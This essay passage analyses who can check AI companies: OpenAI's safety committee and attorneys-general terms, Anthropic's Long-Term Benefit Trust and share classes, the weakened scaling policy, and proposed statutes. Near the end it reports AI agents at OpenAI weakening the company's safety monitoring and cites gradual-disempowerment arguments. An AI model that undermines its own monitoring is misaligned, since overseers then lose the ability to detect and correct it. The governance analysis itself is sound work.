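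OpenAI's safety committee belongs to the nonprofit, so the company's managers cannot dismiss its members. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that the committee can stop the release of a new product. Under Delaware's terms, it can do this even if the product passes OpenAI's risk thresholds.

The board of OpenAI's nonprofit appoints the safety committee from its own members and can presumably replace them by an ordinary vote. When OpenAI restructured, nearly all of the nonprofit's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The Delaware Department of Justice therefore gave OpenAI a year to ensure that at least two nonprofit directors, including the committee's chair, were not on the company's board (*AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). This rule keeps the chair from also helping to run the company, but two directors do not have enough votes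 to stop the others from replacing the chair.

Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for a release to be delayed until the company had dealt with a risk. He declined to say whether it had ever stopped one. That may be proper confidentiality, but it makes the committee hard to judge. The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control of OpenAI "illusory" because he saw no sign that it had ever made the company follow its values. The nonprofit board's firing of Sam Altman in November 2023 is some evidence that it had tried.

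A term in the agreement with the California Department of Justice (2025) may matter more than the committee. It requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions. A director who votes to delay a profitable model therefore has a legal defense if investors object. The term would not have helped in 2023, when the directors were already free to ignore investors and the pressure came mainly from staff.

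The attorneys general are the strongest part of the arrangement because they are elected and OpenAI cannot remove them. According to *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, the nonprofit's directors must report to them twice a year, and senior people from the company must do so every quarter. The nonprofit must also give 21 days' notice before accepting any restriction on its rights over the company, and either attorney general can go to court over a broken condition. The notice period helps because the old arrangement stays in force while somebody objects, as it did for Italeli while the palace delayed. But the notice requirement might not apply if the nonprofit only replaced the committee's chair, and quarterly meetings are too infrequent to catch a release planned for the following week.

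### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic gave outsiders power over its board through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, serve one-year terms, and elect their own successors. A special class of shares lets the trustees elect a growing number of directors (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023).

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with regulators in October before selling shares to the public, the trust now has general authority to elect and remove most of the board. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) puts the number at four of seven directors and describes the trust as opaque but able to stop the company's decisions.

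Anthropic's trustees can stop a model's release only through the directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them with others who agreed. Those directors would then have to instruct the executives and, if necessary, dismiss them.

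The trust can lose even its board majority by leaving a seat empty. One of its four seats fell vacant in May 2026, and the trustees had still not filled it in early October, according to loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by other shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

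The board also has a safety and risk committee. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. The trust fills both their seats, so they have less to fear from Amodei than an ordinary employee does.

It is harder to establish who can overrule the trust. Anthropic disclosed in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. It called this a failsafe for an experimental arrangement. In the post, loops found no such override in the company's charter before the share sale and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

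Anthropic's share sale brought new voting rules. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counts five classes of common stock, only one of which is offered to the public. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters. Employees get a class of stock that votes on a few specified subjects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The shares began trading in November, and Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the sale.

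If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's founders and employees have a legal way to reverse a chief executive's dismissal, as OpenAI's staff did by threatening to leave. If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei, he and the other founders could ask employees to join them in changing the trust, and a new majority could bring him back. The trust could still act faster, because its directors can act at a meeting while its opponents must organise a vote, though OpenAI's staff collected more than 700 signatures in about a day.

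There is a fair case for letting someone override the trust. Its few trustees choose their own successors and could be wrong, and without an override nobody could correct them, which was also the objection to giving Kerr secure tenure. Giving this power to the founders is harder to defend, since they include the executives the trust is supposed to check. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough of the founders have left, though he regards it as a body more for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

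### A promise to pause

A company can also bind itself in advance. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause training or release if its safety measures fell behind what its models could do. The policy set the condition for stopping before anyone knew which model would meet it, so enforcing it did not require an individual brave enough to oppose the chief executive.

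But Anthropic's board could amend the policy after consulting the trust, and in February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause even if competitors did not. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training while competitors continued. The new version kept a much narrower commitment to delay, which depended partly on whether Anthropic thought it was leading the race.

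Kaplan reasonably argues that if a careful company stops and a careless one does not, the careless one gains ground. But that argument applied equally well in 2023, and a promise that lapses once it becomes hard to keep gives little protection. Scullin's letter guaranteeing Isaacs five years as governor-general had the same weakness.

Anthropic has since done more than it was obliged to. Mowshowitz took the October filing to mean that the company would not slow down on its own, but at the end of November Amodei announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Both statements may be sincere, but the company itself decides whether to delay, for how long, and whether AI can be built safely.

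### Checks from outside

Amodei himself wants the law to take some of these decisions away from companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation for the developers of the most advanced models. They would have to assess their models' risks, accept outside testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. The government could block training that was too risky. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable.

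Some of these measures would be easier for a company to get round than others. Anthropic has already invited evaluators in, but for now it can ask them to leave, and it controls their logins much as the lender controlled its overseer's. A law could forbid that. The waiting period is harder to get round because it doesn't depend on anyone's objection. A company that removed every evaluator on the first day would still have to wait the full period. The wait also gives slow institutions time to act, a problem Amodei had raised in June. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares lawmakers to Tolkien's slow-speaking Treebeard.

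Critics object to Anthropic as well as to the plan. After Amodei's first essay on the subject in September, Karpf (2026) agreed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but did not think the industry should police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was about to sell shares. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the November plan was coolly received outside Anthropic. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that a company would be shaping the rules to suit itself.

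Karpf's objection is strongest against voluntary evaluators and weakest against a statute that Anthropic could not repeal. The complaint about capture deserves more attention, since Anthropic can afford expensive audits more easily than a new rival can. But a rule can still be good even if it favours its author. Anthropic would also be giving something up, because the waiting period would slow the use of AI to improve AI, which Mowshowitz says its business plan depends on.

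Toner and McCauley argued in *The Economist* in 2024 that AI companies' self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit. A regulator would face that pressure too, though indirectly. If Congress gave a federal agency the power to block training, AI companies could not dismiss the agency's head, but since *Trump v. Slaughter* the president probably could. A company that wanted a model approved would therefore have reason to lobby the White House.

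### Where the comparison breaks down

The most serious objection to Kerr was that he was unelected and removed a government that had won an election. That objection does not apply to a board that dismisses Sam Altman, because voters did not choose him and overseeing the chief executive is an ordinary part of a board's job. Secure tenure is therefore easier to justify for the people who oversee an AI company than for a governor-general. But the public did not elect directors and trustees either, and the people whom a dangerous model might harm have no vote on any of them, which is an argument for giving the final decision to elected officials or to bodies answerable to them.

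AI companies also have more ways than governments do to weaken a check. Whitlam could seek Kerr's recall, but he could not suspend section 64 of the Constitution while Kerr remained in office. A company can keep its safety committee but give it the test results only a day before launch. It can cancel an evaluator's access or restart a system that somebody has stopped. It can also restructure, as OpenAI did in 2025, when only the attorneys general could insist on terms. Telavi came closest to such tactics in Tuvalu, where he left parliament its powers but did not let it meet. Rules about dismissal don't prevent these tactics, so a guardian's right to information and access needs as much protection as the post.

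AI company boards also face a risk that Kerr did not, because the systems they oversee may act against them without being told to. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its AI agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. Even a director who is secure in office and has the chief executive's full support could be relying on a monitor that no longer works.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation. They forecast that as AI replaces that work, humans may keep formal authority, such as votes and board seats, but gradually lose the influence that made others heed it. States and companies might adapt in ways this forecast leaves out.

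OpenAI's staff prevailed over its board in 2023 because the company could not run without them. Another workforce might use the same influence to stop a reckless chief executive. Amodei wrote in June that AI models already produce most of the code at major AI companies. Anthropic's employees now have a vote on some questions about the trust. If the company comes to need far fewer of them, they will keep that vote, but a threat to resign will carry much less weight than it did at OpenAI.
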